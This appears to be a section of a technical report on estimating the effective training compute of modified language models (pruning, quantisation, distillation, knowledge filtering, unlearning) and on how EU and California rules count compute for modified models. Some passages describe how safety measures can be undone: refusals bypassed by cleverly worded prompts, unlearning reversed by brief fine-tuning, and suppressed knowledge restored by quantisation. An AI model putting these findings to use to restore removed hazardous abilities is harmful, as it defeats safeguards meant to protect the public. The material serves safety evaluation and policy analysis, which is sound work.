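In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping dispute the explanation as well as the extrapolation. They quantised hundreds of snapshots from six open training projects. One of the models, Apertus 8B, is the same size as the base model and was trained on the same amount of data.

One study found that the damage from quantisation depends mostly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. During that period, the damage from 4-bit quantisation barely changed after an early rise, but it increased sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

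The three researchers also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. When they held the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end, quantisation did about the same damage however long the run was. They think the earlier studies mixed up the effects of data and learning rate. In the Pythia study, for example, later snapshots had been trained on more data, but the learning rate had also fallen further by then.

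The amount of data may still matter somewhat. When Kumar and colleagues' experiment was repeated with the new schedule, damage to a 70-million-parameter model still grew with data, though more slowly. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a different schedule on a 30-million-parameter model and found the same trend. But the case that data alone drives the damage looks weak for large models.

Parameters, tokens and bits are not enough to predict how much effective compute a model loses when quantised. Two models with identical training compute can lose different amounts at 4 bits. Later changes to a model also affect how much it loses. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts made the model more robust to 3-bit quantisation, while the next stage, which taught general reasoning, made it much less robust. The released model is a weighted average of two snapshots and lost less than either, so averaging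 can raise the effective compute of a quantised model with almost no extra compute.

A developer can also repair some of the damage by training the model further while simulating the rounding. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that, for a given total number of training tokens, such a model needs a minimum bit width to match the full-precision one. This minimum is lower for larger models.

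Some recent methods reduce precision much further with very little data. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) restricts each weight to three possible values, or about 1.58 bits, in reasoning models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The method uses 4 million tokens. Even if it needs a full backward pass, that is only about 4e16 FLOP for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. On four mathematics and coding tests, the quantised Qwen3-1.7B reached over 90% of the average score of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with about 2 billion parameters that was trained with three-valued weights from the start. According to the study, this took a million times fewer tokens, but the comparison leaves out the pre-training of Qwen3-1.7B. Smaller models lost more performance, as did models that activate only part of their network for each token.

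### Pruning with retraining

Retraining can repair much of the damage from pruning. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Meta's LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. In one test, the pruned model's perplexity fell from 10.29 to 7.32 after only 4.4 billion tokens of retraining. 6ND, recomputed at the new size, would be almost the same before and after retraining.

For the final models, Xia and colleagues used 0.4 billion tokens to choose what to remove and 50 billion to retrain. That is about 8.3e20 FLOP for the larger model, or 1% of the 8.4e22 used to train its parent, LLaMA2-7B. On average across 11 tests, the larger model slightly outperformed OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which was trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues say their method needs only 3% of the compute of training such a model from scratch, but that figure excludes the parent's training.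 With it included, the pruned model's total is nearly five times OpenLLaMA's.

Nvidia's Minitron method adds distillation to pruning. The developer runs about a thousand text samples through the model to find its least active parts, removes them, and retrains what is left to match the original model's probabilities. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same size and amount of training data as the base model. They pruned it to 4 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens. Because they didn't have Meta's training data, they first trained the 8B model on about another 100 billion tokens of their own data.

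| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Share of parent's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the pruned model | 6 × 4e9 × 9.4e10 | 2.3e21 | 0.3% |
| Teacher's forward passes | 2 × 8e9 × 9.4e10 | 1.5e21 | 0.2% |
| Subtotal | | 3.8e21 | 0.5% |
| Adapting the teacher | 6 × 8e9 × 1e11 | 4.8e21 | 0.7% |
| Total | | 8.6e21 | 1.2% |

(The actual models have 4.5 billion parameters, which adds about 3e20 FLOP.)

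The adaptation takes more compute than everything else combined, but whether it counts can depend on whether the developer prunes the model before or after adapting it. If the adaptation comes first, some of the weights it changed end up in the smaller model. If the developer instead prunes the original model and adapts the teacher in parallel, the adaptation doesn't change the smaller model's weights, and the European Commission's exclusion for teachers could apply. Sreenivas and colleagues tried both orders on a larger model and found that they worked about equally well.

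Chip time is again a poor guide to compute. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, also counts 194 billion tokens for the whole process and estimates that it took at least 120 hours on 256 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that chip time would give 4.4e22 FLOP, five times the total in the table. However, *UniComp* based the hours on an assumed processing speed, which implies a utilisation of only about 8%.

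### Does pruning save compute?

Training a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6e23 FLOP, about 95 times the compute used for pruning and distillation alone and 42 times the total when the teacher's adaptation is included. The pruned model's total rises to 7.3e23 FLOP if the parent's training is also counted, twice as much as training from scratch. As with distillation, pruning saves compute only if the larger model already exists or has other uses. A developer who wants both sizes would need about 7.3e23 FLOP with pruning and 1.08e24 without, a saving of a third. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate a 1.8-fold saving for a family of three Nemotron models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters.

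Frantar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2023 experiments with image models. They set half the weights of well-trained models to zero in a pruning stage that used 5.6% of the original training budget. Training sparse models from scratch to the same loss would have taken 4.4 to 4.9 times as much data as the pruning stage, but only about a quarter as much as the original training and pruning combined.

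We can also fix the compute budget and compare the results. The 3.8e21 FLOP spent on pruning and distilling the Llama model is enough to train a new 4-billion-parameter model on only about 157 billion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with Nemotron models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with a score of 25% expected from guessing.

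| 4-billion-parameter model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15 billion, ordinary retraining | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15 billion, distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned in two steps via 8 billion, distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

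They describe all the runs except the one with 400 billion tokens as using equal compute. But by the usual formulas, distillation with a 15-billion-parameter teacher took about 5.6e21 FLOP, while the shorter run from scratch took 3.8e21. The conclusion still holds, because the 400-billion-token run from scratch took 1.0e22 FLOP and scored close to chance on MMLU.

These scores also give a rough lower bound on effective compute. The distilled models outperformed a model trained from scratch with 1.0e22 FLOP, so their effective compute must be above that figure if that model's training is the reference recipe. Minitron 8B, also pruned from Nemotron-4 15B, gives a tighter bound. With only about 7.6e21 FLOP of direct compute, it scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 54.7 for Nemotron-3 8B, whose training took about 1.9e23 FLOP. Better data probably explains part of the difference, since Nemotron-3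 belongs to an earlier generation.

Developers still use this method, for example to make the compressed Polish model described in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026). But the parent's total compute is not always available. Sreenivas and colleagues also pruned Mistral NeMo 12B to 8 billion parameters, and the result beat Llama 3.1 8B on all nine tests they report. Their own work took about 3.6e22 FLOP, counting the teacher. They could not say how many tokens Mistral had used, so anyone who wants to include the parent's total would have to estimate it.

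### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

A pruned model can have several values of effective compute because pruning damages some abilities more than others. Xia and colleagues used a scaling law to predict the loss that a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model would reach if trained from scratch, and compared this with the loss of their pruned model of the same size. After retraining on the usual mix of data, the pruned model's loss was lower than predicted on code and considerably higher on general web text. They suggest that pruning preserves more knowledge of small, predictable domains. To even out these differences, they had to raise the share of one large web dataset from 15% to 49% of the retraining data.

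Pruning seems to damage factual knowledge especially badly. The 2.7-billion-parameter version kept most of LLaMA2-7B's score on SciQ, a set of simple science questions (90.8 against 93.7). On Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts, it scored 16.5 against the parent's 28.8. (The published table seems to have swapped the parent's result with the one next to it.) On MMLU it fell from 46.6 to 26.4, close to chance. Other models of its size did no better, so the low MMLU score may reflect its size more than the pruning.

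Choosing what to prune by its effect on loss can produce a worse model. Sreenivas and colleagues removed 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Removing the layers that ranked as least important individually gave a lower loss than removing a block of consecutive layers. But the lower-loss model scored 50% on Winogrande, a common-sense test on which guessing also scores 50%, while the other model scored 59.5%. The difference persisted during retraining.

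Even models with the same size, parent and retraining can differ greatly. One of the two 4-billion-parameter Llama models has half as many layers as its parent, and the other has narrower layers:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Narrower layers | Half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| Winogrande | 77.3 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 42.3 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
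| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |

The two pruned models have the same parent's total and the same recomputed figure. That seems reasonable on most tests, but on GSM8K one model kept 85% of the parent's score and the other kept 35%. The model with narrower layers did better than Nemotron-3 8B on MMLU and GSM8K but worse on HellaSwag and Winogrande. If Nemotron-3's training is the reference, the pruned model's effective compute is above 1.9e23 FLOP by the first two tests and below it by the other two.

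Some of the missing ability was easy to recover. After Nvidia fine-tuned both models to follow instructions, starting with mathematics and code, the one with half the layers scored 71.1 on GSM8K and the other scored 79.8, compared with 83.8 for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They remained much weaker at programming, scoring 42.7 and 47.0 on HumanEval, another coding test, compared with 72.6 for Meta's model. Both beat Meta's model at calling external software functions. Nvidia and Meta used different fine-tuning data, so these differences are not due to pruning alone. Isolating the effect of pruning would require fine-tuning the unpruned model on Nvidia's data as well.

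## Which modifications cannot be placed on a single compute scale?

A single effective-compute figure describes a modified model only if some model trained with the reference recipe would perform like it on every task that matters. Suppose a model trained with the reference recipe and compute C scores fi(C) on task i, and the modified model scores si. The modified model's effective compute on that task is the value Ci for which fi(Ci) = si. A single figure is enough if all the Ci agree to within measurement error. If they don't, no model trained with the reference recipe matches the modified model on all these tasks, and reporting a single figure requires choosing one task or taking an average.

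Ordinary training roughly meets the condition because it improves most abilities together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), ten times more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount on tasks as different as language understanding, image recognition and code generation. But the agreement is never exact, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute still differ widely in reasoning, following instructions and answering specialist questions. So a fair check compares the spread of a modified model's Ci with the spread among ordinary models.

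Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, produced models that fail this check by a wide margin. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out of them in three ways. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the third method, biology articles could change only a small reserved set of weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. For each subject, they used unfiltered models to fit a curve of loss against compute, and used that curve to convert each model's loss into training compute. The table gives the results as shares of the unfiltered model's compute, where general knowledge means culture, geography and history.

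| Model | Effective compute, biology | Effective compute, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 115% |
| Reserved weights deleted | 1% | 95% |

The last model keeps between 1% and 95% of its effective compute, depending on the subject. It keeps 62% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which overlap with biology. The average of these three shares is 53%, which is wrong for all of them. The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the training budget stayed the same and more of it went to other subjects. The 1% is the least certain figure because it lies just outside the measured range, since the smallest model behind the curves took about 2% of the largest one's compute.

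In a variant with looser restrictions on the biology articles, the deletion cut the model's effective compute on biology from 70% to 12% of the unfiltered model's. Setting weights to zero takes almost no operations, so the recorded compute did not change.

A scale with several dimensions would suit such models better. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a simple power law cannot capture how model families differ across several abilities at once. But such a scale would not provide the single number that a legal threshold needs.

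### Uneven gains and deliberate losses

Specialisation can make a model's gains just as uneven. NIST, the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek-R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528, on the same eight benchmarks. The score rose from 25.4% to 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, but fell from 82.7% to 81.9% on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages. Judged by MMMLU, the update added no effective training compute, though it may have added a lot judged by SWE-bench. Some of this contrast comes from the tests, since the seven models NIST compared were within 10 points of one another on MMMLU but differed by up to 41 points on SWE-bench. Converting scores to compute properly would therefore require a separate curve for each test.

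The gain from reinforcement-learning compute also depends on the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that one unit of log compute added 9.5 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when the training mix combined mathematics and code, and 5.7 points in the other training run.

Removing knowledge can produce much larger gaps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text from which a classifier had removed the medical tokens. At the largest size, the filtered model's loss on medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. When whole medical documents were removed instead, the matching unfiltered model used only about 30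 times less compute.

The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse on biology and no worse on subjects less related to medicine. The factor grew with model size, so measuring it on a small model would understate it for a large one.

Moonshot AI removed knowledge from a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute and gains in every domain. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But Moonshot had also removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the removal scored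 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot says the released model is weaker in this area than the most advanced closed models, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The removal doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The equivalent reduction in training compute, which would apply only to hacking, depends on how steeply scores on this test rise with capability. If the test had the same slope as ARC-AGI, the model would have lost about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equivalent to dividing its training compute by roughly 2. With WeirdML's slope, it would have lost 10 points, equivalent to dividing by about 9.

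Kimi K3's performance was already uneven before this. Fortune (2026) reported that it consistently ranked in the top three on Moonshot's published benchmarks. But in tests described by NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5.

### What a model will do and what it can do

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but it can leave the model's knowledge of the answers intact. Suppose the base model scores 70% on a medical exam with four options per question, and after refusal training it declines nine questions in ten. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to 7%. A model with random weights would score about 25%, so no amount of training compute, not even zero, corresponds to the new score. Yet if a user gets past the refusals with a cleverly worded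 prompt, the model scores 70% again.

Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model to scramble what it knows about a subject. To test how long this lasts, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated with one such method, RMU, as well as their filtered models and the one with deleted weights. They trained each on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's.

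| How the model lost its biology | Biology tokens needed to recover | All tokens, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.7% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 4.6% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 5% |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 million | 5% |

A low biology score on the released model doesn't show whether the ability is missing or a little more training would restore it. Effective compute depends on whether the tester may fine-tune the model first. For a model with public weights, the estimate after fine-tuning seems more relevant to misuse, because anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it too.

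A tester also has to rule out refusals before treating a low score as a lack of ability. This was not a problem with Kimi K3, since its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits in the tests NIST describes.

### Merged, combined and expanded models

Combining several models adds up their training compute, but usually not their abilities. A system that sent each of the eight benchmarks in the NIST results to whichever of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on it would average 81.9%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 alone. Its training compute would be the sum of both models' totals. Choosing a model for each question could work better, but it would help only on questions that GPT-5 gets wrong and Opus 4 gets right.

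Voting has a similar limit. If three models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right on

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote gains nothing. Models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes, so the real figure should lie somewhere in between. In either case the system has three times the training compute behind it and uses three times as many operations per answer.

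Merging avoids the extra operations by averaging the weights, but it can ruin the model. Two networks trained from different random starting values may learn similar things, but neurons in the same position have no particular relation to each other, so averaging the weights mixes unrelated parts. If two such models were each trained like the base model, their training would take 1.44e24 FLOP in total, but the merged model's effective compute could be close to zero. Merging works better when the models share an ancestor and have stayed close to it, like the two snapshots averaged to make SmolLM3.

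Expansion is easier to place on a compute scale. The developer puts a small model's weights into part of a larger network, fills the rest with new weights or ones derived from the old, and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 to 4.2. Their range combines several methods and kinds of model:

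| Method | Model | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Mango | DeiT-B, an image model | 76% |
| Mango | GPT-Base | 60% |
| Multi-level training | Transformers | up to 52% |
| LiGO | BERT-Base | 45% |
| Mango | BERT-Base | 39% |
| Progressive subnetworks | BERT-Base | 33% |
| LiGO | GPT2-Medium | 23% |
| Staged training | Language models | up to 22% |

Without the image model, the top of the range is 60%. The named language models are also tiny by current standards, so the savings may not hold for large ones.

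The saving also depends on how much compute went into training the small model. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the expanded model needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. If a developer expanded the base model into one that would take 2e24 FLOP to train from scratch, and again saved half, the new training would take 1e24 FLOP. Adding the base model's 7.2e23 FLOP brings the total to 1.72e24 FLOP, an overall saving of only 14%.

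If the developer trains the expanded model on general text, its abilities should improve together, as they do in ordinary training. A single effective compute figure may then be enough, as long as tests on several tasks give similar estimates.

### Compute at the time of use

A model's performance also depends on how much compute it may use per answer. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. The base model uses about 1.6e10 FLOP per generated token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6e13 FLOP and a hundred such attempts take about 1.6e15.

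Pistillo and Villalobos collected exchange rates between this inference compute and training compute, based on work from 2022 to 2024:

| Setting | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| One mathematics benchmark, best of several answers | 10 times | 5 times |
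| One coding benchmark, repeated attempts | 1,000 times | over 100 times |

At the rate in the third row, the base model with ten attempts would match one trained with 3.6e24 FLOP. With a hundred attempts, it would match one trained with 1.8e25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The weights are identical in both cases, so the figure depends on the number of attempts as well as the model.

These rates have limits. On most tasks, performance levels off after the first 100- to 1,000-fold increase. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example with automatic tests. Each answer also costs more, which makes the method unattractive for a service with many users.

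Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert inference compute above the usual level into training compute and add it to the total. Their example is a model trained with 1e24 FLOP that uses 1e15 FLOP per request instead of 1e11. They treat this as an increase of three orders of magnitude and multiply the training compute by 100, but the increase is four orders of magnitude. The starting value is a bigger problem, because a model of that kind uses roughly 1e11 FLOP for a single token, not a whole request. An answer of 10,000 tokens would reach 1e15 FLOP without any special technique, and the rule would then put an ordinary reasoning model at 1e26 FLOP.

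Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for reasoning models equate extended thinking with roughly three times the training compute. This exchange rate between inference and training compute can also change when a developer modifies the model. In the 2026 chess experiments, reinforcement learning helped much less over 16 attempts than on a single one, so the tuned models had less to gain from repeated sampling. An exchange rate measured before such training may therefore overstate the value of repeated sampling afterwards.

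The inference compute allowed for each answer can also change which of two models is better. A version of the base model pruned to 4 billion parameters can write two answers with the operations the original needs for one. If ten times as many answers are worth five times the training compute, twice as many are worth about 1.6 times. At equal inference compute, the pruned model would then be better if it kept more than 62% of the base model's effective compute. In the earlier pruning example, it kept only about a third.

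### Several modifications in a row

Published gains from different techniques do not simply multiply, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same for training from scratch. A threefold gain and a twofold gain combine into a sixfold gain only if the second technique helps the modified model as much as it helped the original.

Suppose two changes each lower the base model's loss by 0.02, which is worth 1.7 times the compute under the published constants and the best split. If they correct different errors, the loss falls by 0.04, which is worth 3.0 times the compute. That is slightly more than the product of the two gains (1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 2.9), because the second change starts from a flatter part of the curve. If they correct the same errors, the loss falls by only 0.02 and the combined gain is 1.7. Compression during training is one of the few cases where multiplying works well, as experiments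 by Panferov and colleagues showed.

Rathi and Radford combined pre-training data filtering with refusal training. They filtered the pre-training text differently for several chat models with 1.8 billion parameters, then gave all the models the same refusal training. The models learned to decline medical questions and answer everyday ones.

After refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and everyday questions barely more often. The model trained without medical documents declined everyday questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had an easier task, because it only needed to distinguish text it had been trained on from text it had not. The refusal training used the same method and data each time, so its direct compute does not capture these differences.

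The order of modifications can matter too. Suppose a quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1, and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Rounding afterwards gives 0.4, the same as without fine-tuning. If the developer rounds first and then trains a 16-bit adapter, the adapter preserves the change.

Small changes of this kind can have large effects when many weights are involved. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Quantisation normally lowers a model's effective compute, but here it would raise the model's effective compute on the suppressed subject. Other pairs of modifications are less sensitive to order. When Nvidia pruned a large model, it made little difference whether the company adapted the teacher to its own data before or alongside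 the pruning.

### Missing records are a different problem

A modified model does not fit a single compute scale if its compute figure could not be calculated even with complete logs for every model involved. Some other figures are unavailable only because nobody kept or published the records.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is hard to place on a single compute scale, partly because some of its training history is not public. NVIDIA's model page for its predecessor, K3, lists the pre-training datasets as undisclosed. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Complete logs would show whether Moonshot did so and how much compute went into K3.1 Pro's extra training, but they would not give a single effective-compute figure, because the model nearly matches Opus 5.5 at coding and is deliberately weaker at hacking.

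The compute behind model-written text in public data is also hard to count because records are missing. If every web page named the model that wrote it, a developer could in principle add up that compute. Developers disclose little even about their own work. In 2025, Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

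Researchers can estimate a model's effective compute from its test results and a reference curve, even if they do not know which models it was derived from. But they can draw that curve only from models whose training compute is known. When developers keep the training compute of unmodified models secret, modified models become harder to place on the scale, including those whose own developers have published everything.

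## What do laws and company safety rules say about modified models?

Laws about modified models must establish who is responsible for the modified model and how to count its compute. The EU compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training. California and New York add the compute from later training to the original total. Anthropic and OpenAI for a time tied their safety tests to growth in effective compute.

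### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier (anyone other than the original provider or those working on its behalf) becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

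For the base model, the threshold is 7.2e23 / 3 = 2.4e23 FLOP. Full fine-tuning takes 4.8e10 FLOP per token at this size, so a modifier would reach the threshold after 5 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion with LoRA. The reinforcement-learning run in the earlier example took 3.1e20 FLOP, so a modifier would have to repeat it more than 770 times to reach the threshold.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of a legal threshold. The cutoff is 3.3e24 FLOP (a third of 1e25) if the original model is classified as posing systemic risk, and 3.3e22 FLOP (a third of 1e23) otherwise. For the base model, the lower cutoff corresponds to about 0.7 trillion tokens. Secrecy about the original model's compute can therefore make the rule much stricter for the modifier. It lowers the cutoff by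 a factor of seven for the base model, and would lower it by a factor of five for a systemic-risk model trained with 5e25 FLOP.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The reason given is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

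The European Commission can amend or withdraw these non-binding guidelines. Its FAQ gives the same one-third figure and adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2025, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion and called it primarily forward-looking. Some now meet it easily. By Cursor's figures, its work on Composer 2.5 took several times as much compute as training the original Kimi K2.5. Thomson-1.0-Large is closer to the threshold. Using the published count of 4.6e23 FLOP, it exceeds a third of the original's compute only if the Qwen model took less than about 1.4e24 FLOP to train. At 17 billion active parameters, that means fewer than 13.5 trillion training tokens. The published count is probably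 too high, so whether Thomson Reuters appears to be a provider could depend on an error in the utilisation figure.

### Why the original provider's changes count as the same model

The one-third threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer trained the base model on another 5 trillion tokens, the European Commission would still treat the result as the same model. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the same interpretation.

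Developers use distillation, quantisation and merging repeatedly while building a model, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. For this reason, the European Commission treats the resulting versions as one model. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. It must also monitor the total compute throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total reaches 1e25 FLOP.

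It is unclear how this scheme applies to distilled models. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter teacher described earlier (3.6e25 FLOP) releases its 8-billion-parameter student. Under the counting annex, the student's total is at most 8.5e23 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. But the guidelines list distillation as one of the ways a provider develops a model, so on a broad reading the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle and the systemic-risk duties cover it too. However, a student that starts from random weights has its own large training run, which supports treating it as a separate model. The guidelines do not work through this case.

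When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, the customer supplies the data but the original provider runs the training, so it is unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The European Commission would decide this case by case, and suggests looking at who controls the weights. A customer who never receives the weights therefore seems less likely to become a provider.

### Does a third more compute change a model significantly?

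The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, but the scaling law suggests that more training on general text would change it only slightly. Under the published constants, training the base model on a third more data multiplies the data term by (4/3)^(−0.28) ≈ 0.92, which lowers the predicted loss by 0.0065, or 0.3%. Under the refitted constants, the loss falls by 0.2%. With the published constants and the best split of compute between model size and data, multiplying training compute by only about 1.2 would give the same improvement.

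Targeted training can change a model far more while staying far below the one-third compute threshold, as in the earlier examples of R1-Zero and GSM8K. The threshold therefore misses the modifications that most clearly change what a model can do, as does the proposed 15% cut-off for the United States. The European Commission could still treat someone who makes such a modification as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition itself.

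The case for a relative threshold is stronger than the case for setting it at one third. The European Commission points out that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow less data for larger models. But the original compute also depends on how many tokens the model was trained on, which the guidelines do not discuss. A second model with 8 billion parameters might have been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of the base model's 15 trillion. Training each model on another 2 trillion tokens would exceed a third of the original compute for the second model (1 trillion tokens' worth) but not for the base model.

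This difference is reasonable. Under the published constants, the extra 2 trillion tokens lower the second model's loss by 0.018 and the base model's by only 0.003. A relative threshold roughly reflects the diminishing returns of further training, although the choice of one third is arbitrary.

The guidelines also don't specify how to treat a series of modifications. Suppose one company adds 30% to the base model's training compute and another adds 30% to the result. Each adds less than a third of the compute of the model it started from, but the final model has had 69% more training compute than the original. The guidelines also don't specify whether one company's successive fine-tunes count together, as they would under the 15% proposal.

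### When the total crosses the threshold but the modification stays below a third

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8e24 FLOP, below the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 1e25, and another company trains it with 2.5e24 more. The second company does not meet the criterion for becoming a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute (2.67e24 FLOP). But the annex counts the compute behind inherited weights, so the modified model's total is 1.05e25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that a model above 1e25 has high-impact capabilities.

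It is unclear who would then have to notify the European Commission. The first company never trained a model above the threshold, and the second is not a provider under the one-third criterion. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5e24 and 1e25 FLOP, since adding a third to 7.5e24 gives 1e25.

The European Commission could close the gap in two ways. It could decide that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the second company a provider under the general test. It can also designate, on its own initiative, a model as posing systemic risk. Separately, a court might reject the conclusion that nobody is responsible, because the guidelines cannot override the Act.

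The gap disappears if the second company doesn't know how much compute the original took. The fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk is 3.3e22 FLOP, and the modification used 75 times that. Measurement error could also matter. The European Commission allows a 30% margin, so a reported 8e24 FLOP could be anything from 5.6e24 to 1.04e25. A third of that is between 1.9e24 and 3.5e24, so the true threshold could be above or below the modification's 2.5e24.

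### California adds later training to the total

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

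The law sets no minimum share for fine-tuning, so it avoids the loophole in the 15% proposal. It also mentions integer operations, which makes clear that the arithmetic of one-bit models counts.

It is less clear whether a downstream modifier counts as a frontier developer, which is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9e25 FLOP, and a second trains it with 2e25 more. The total exceeds 1e26, so the result seems to be a frontier model, but the second company has used only 2e25 FLOP itself. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, which leaves a gap like the EU's. A stricter reading would count the original run towards the second company's compute, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run.

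The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

California also regulates modifications to models that are already above its compute threshold. Before or when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The Act doesn't specify how much change makes a model "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide this, and they could use compute, test results or any other criterion.

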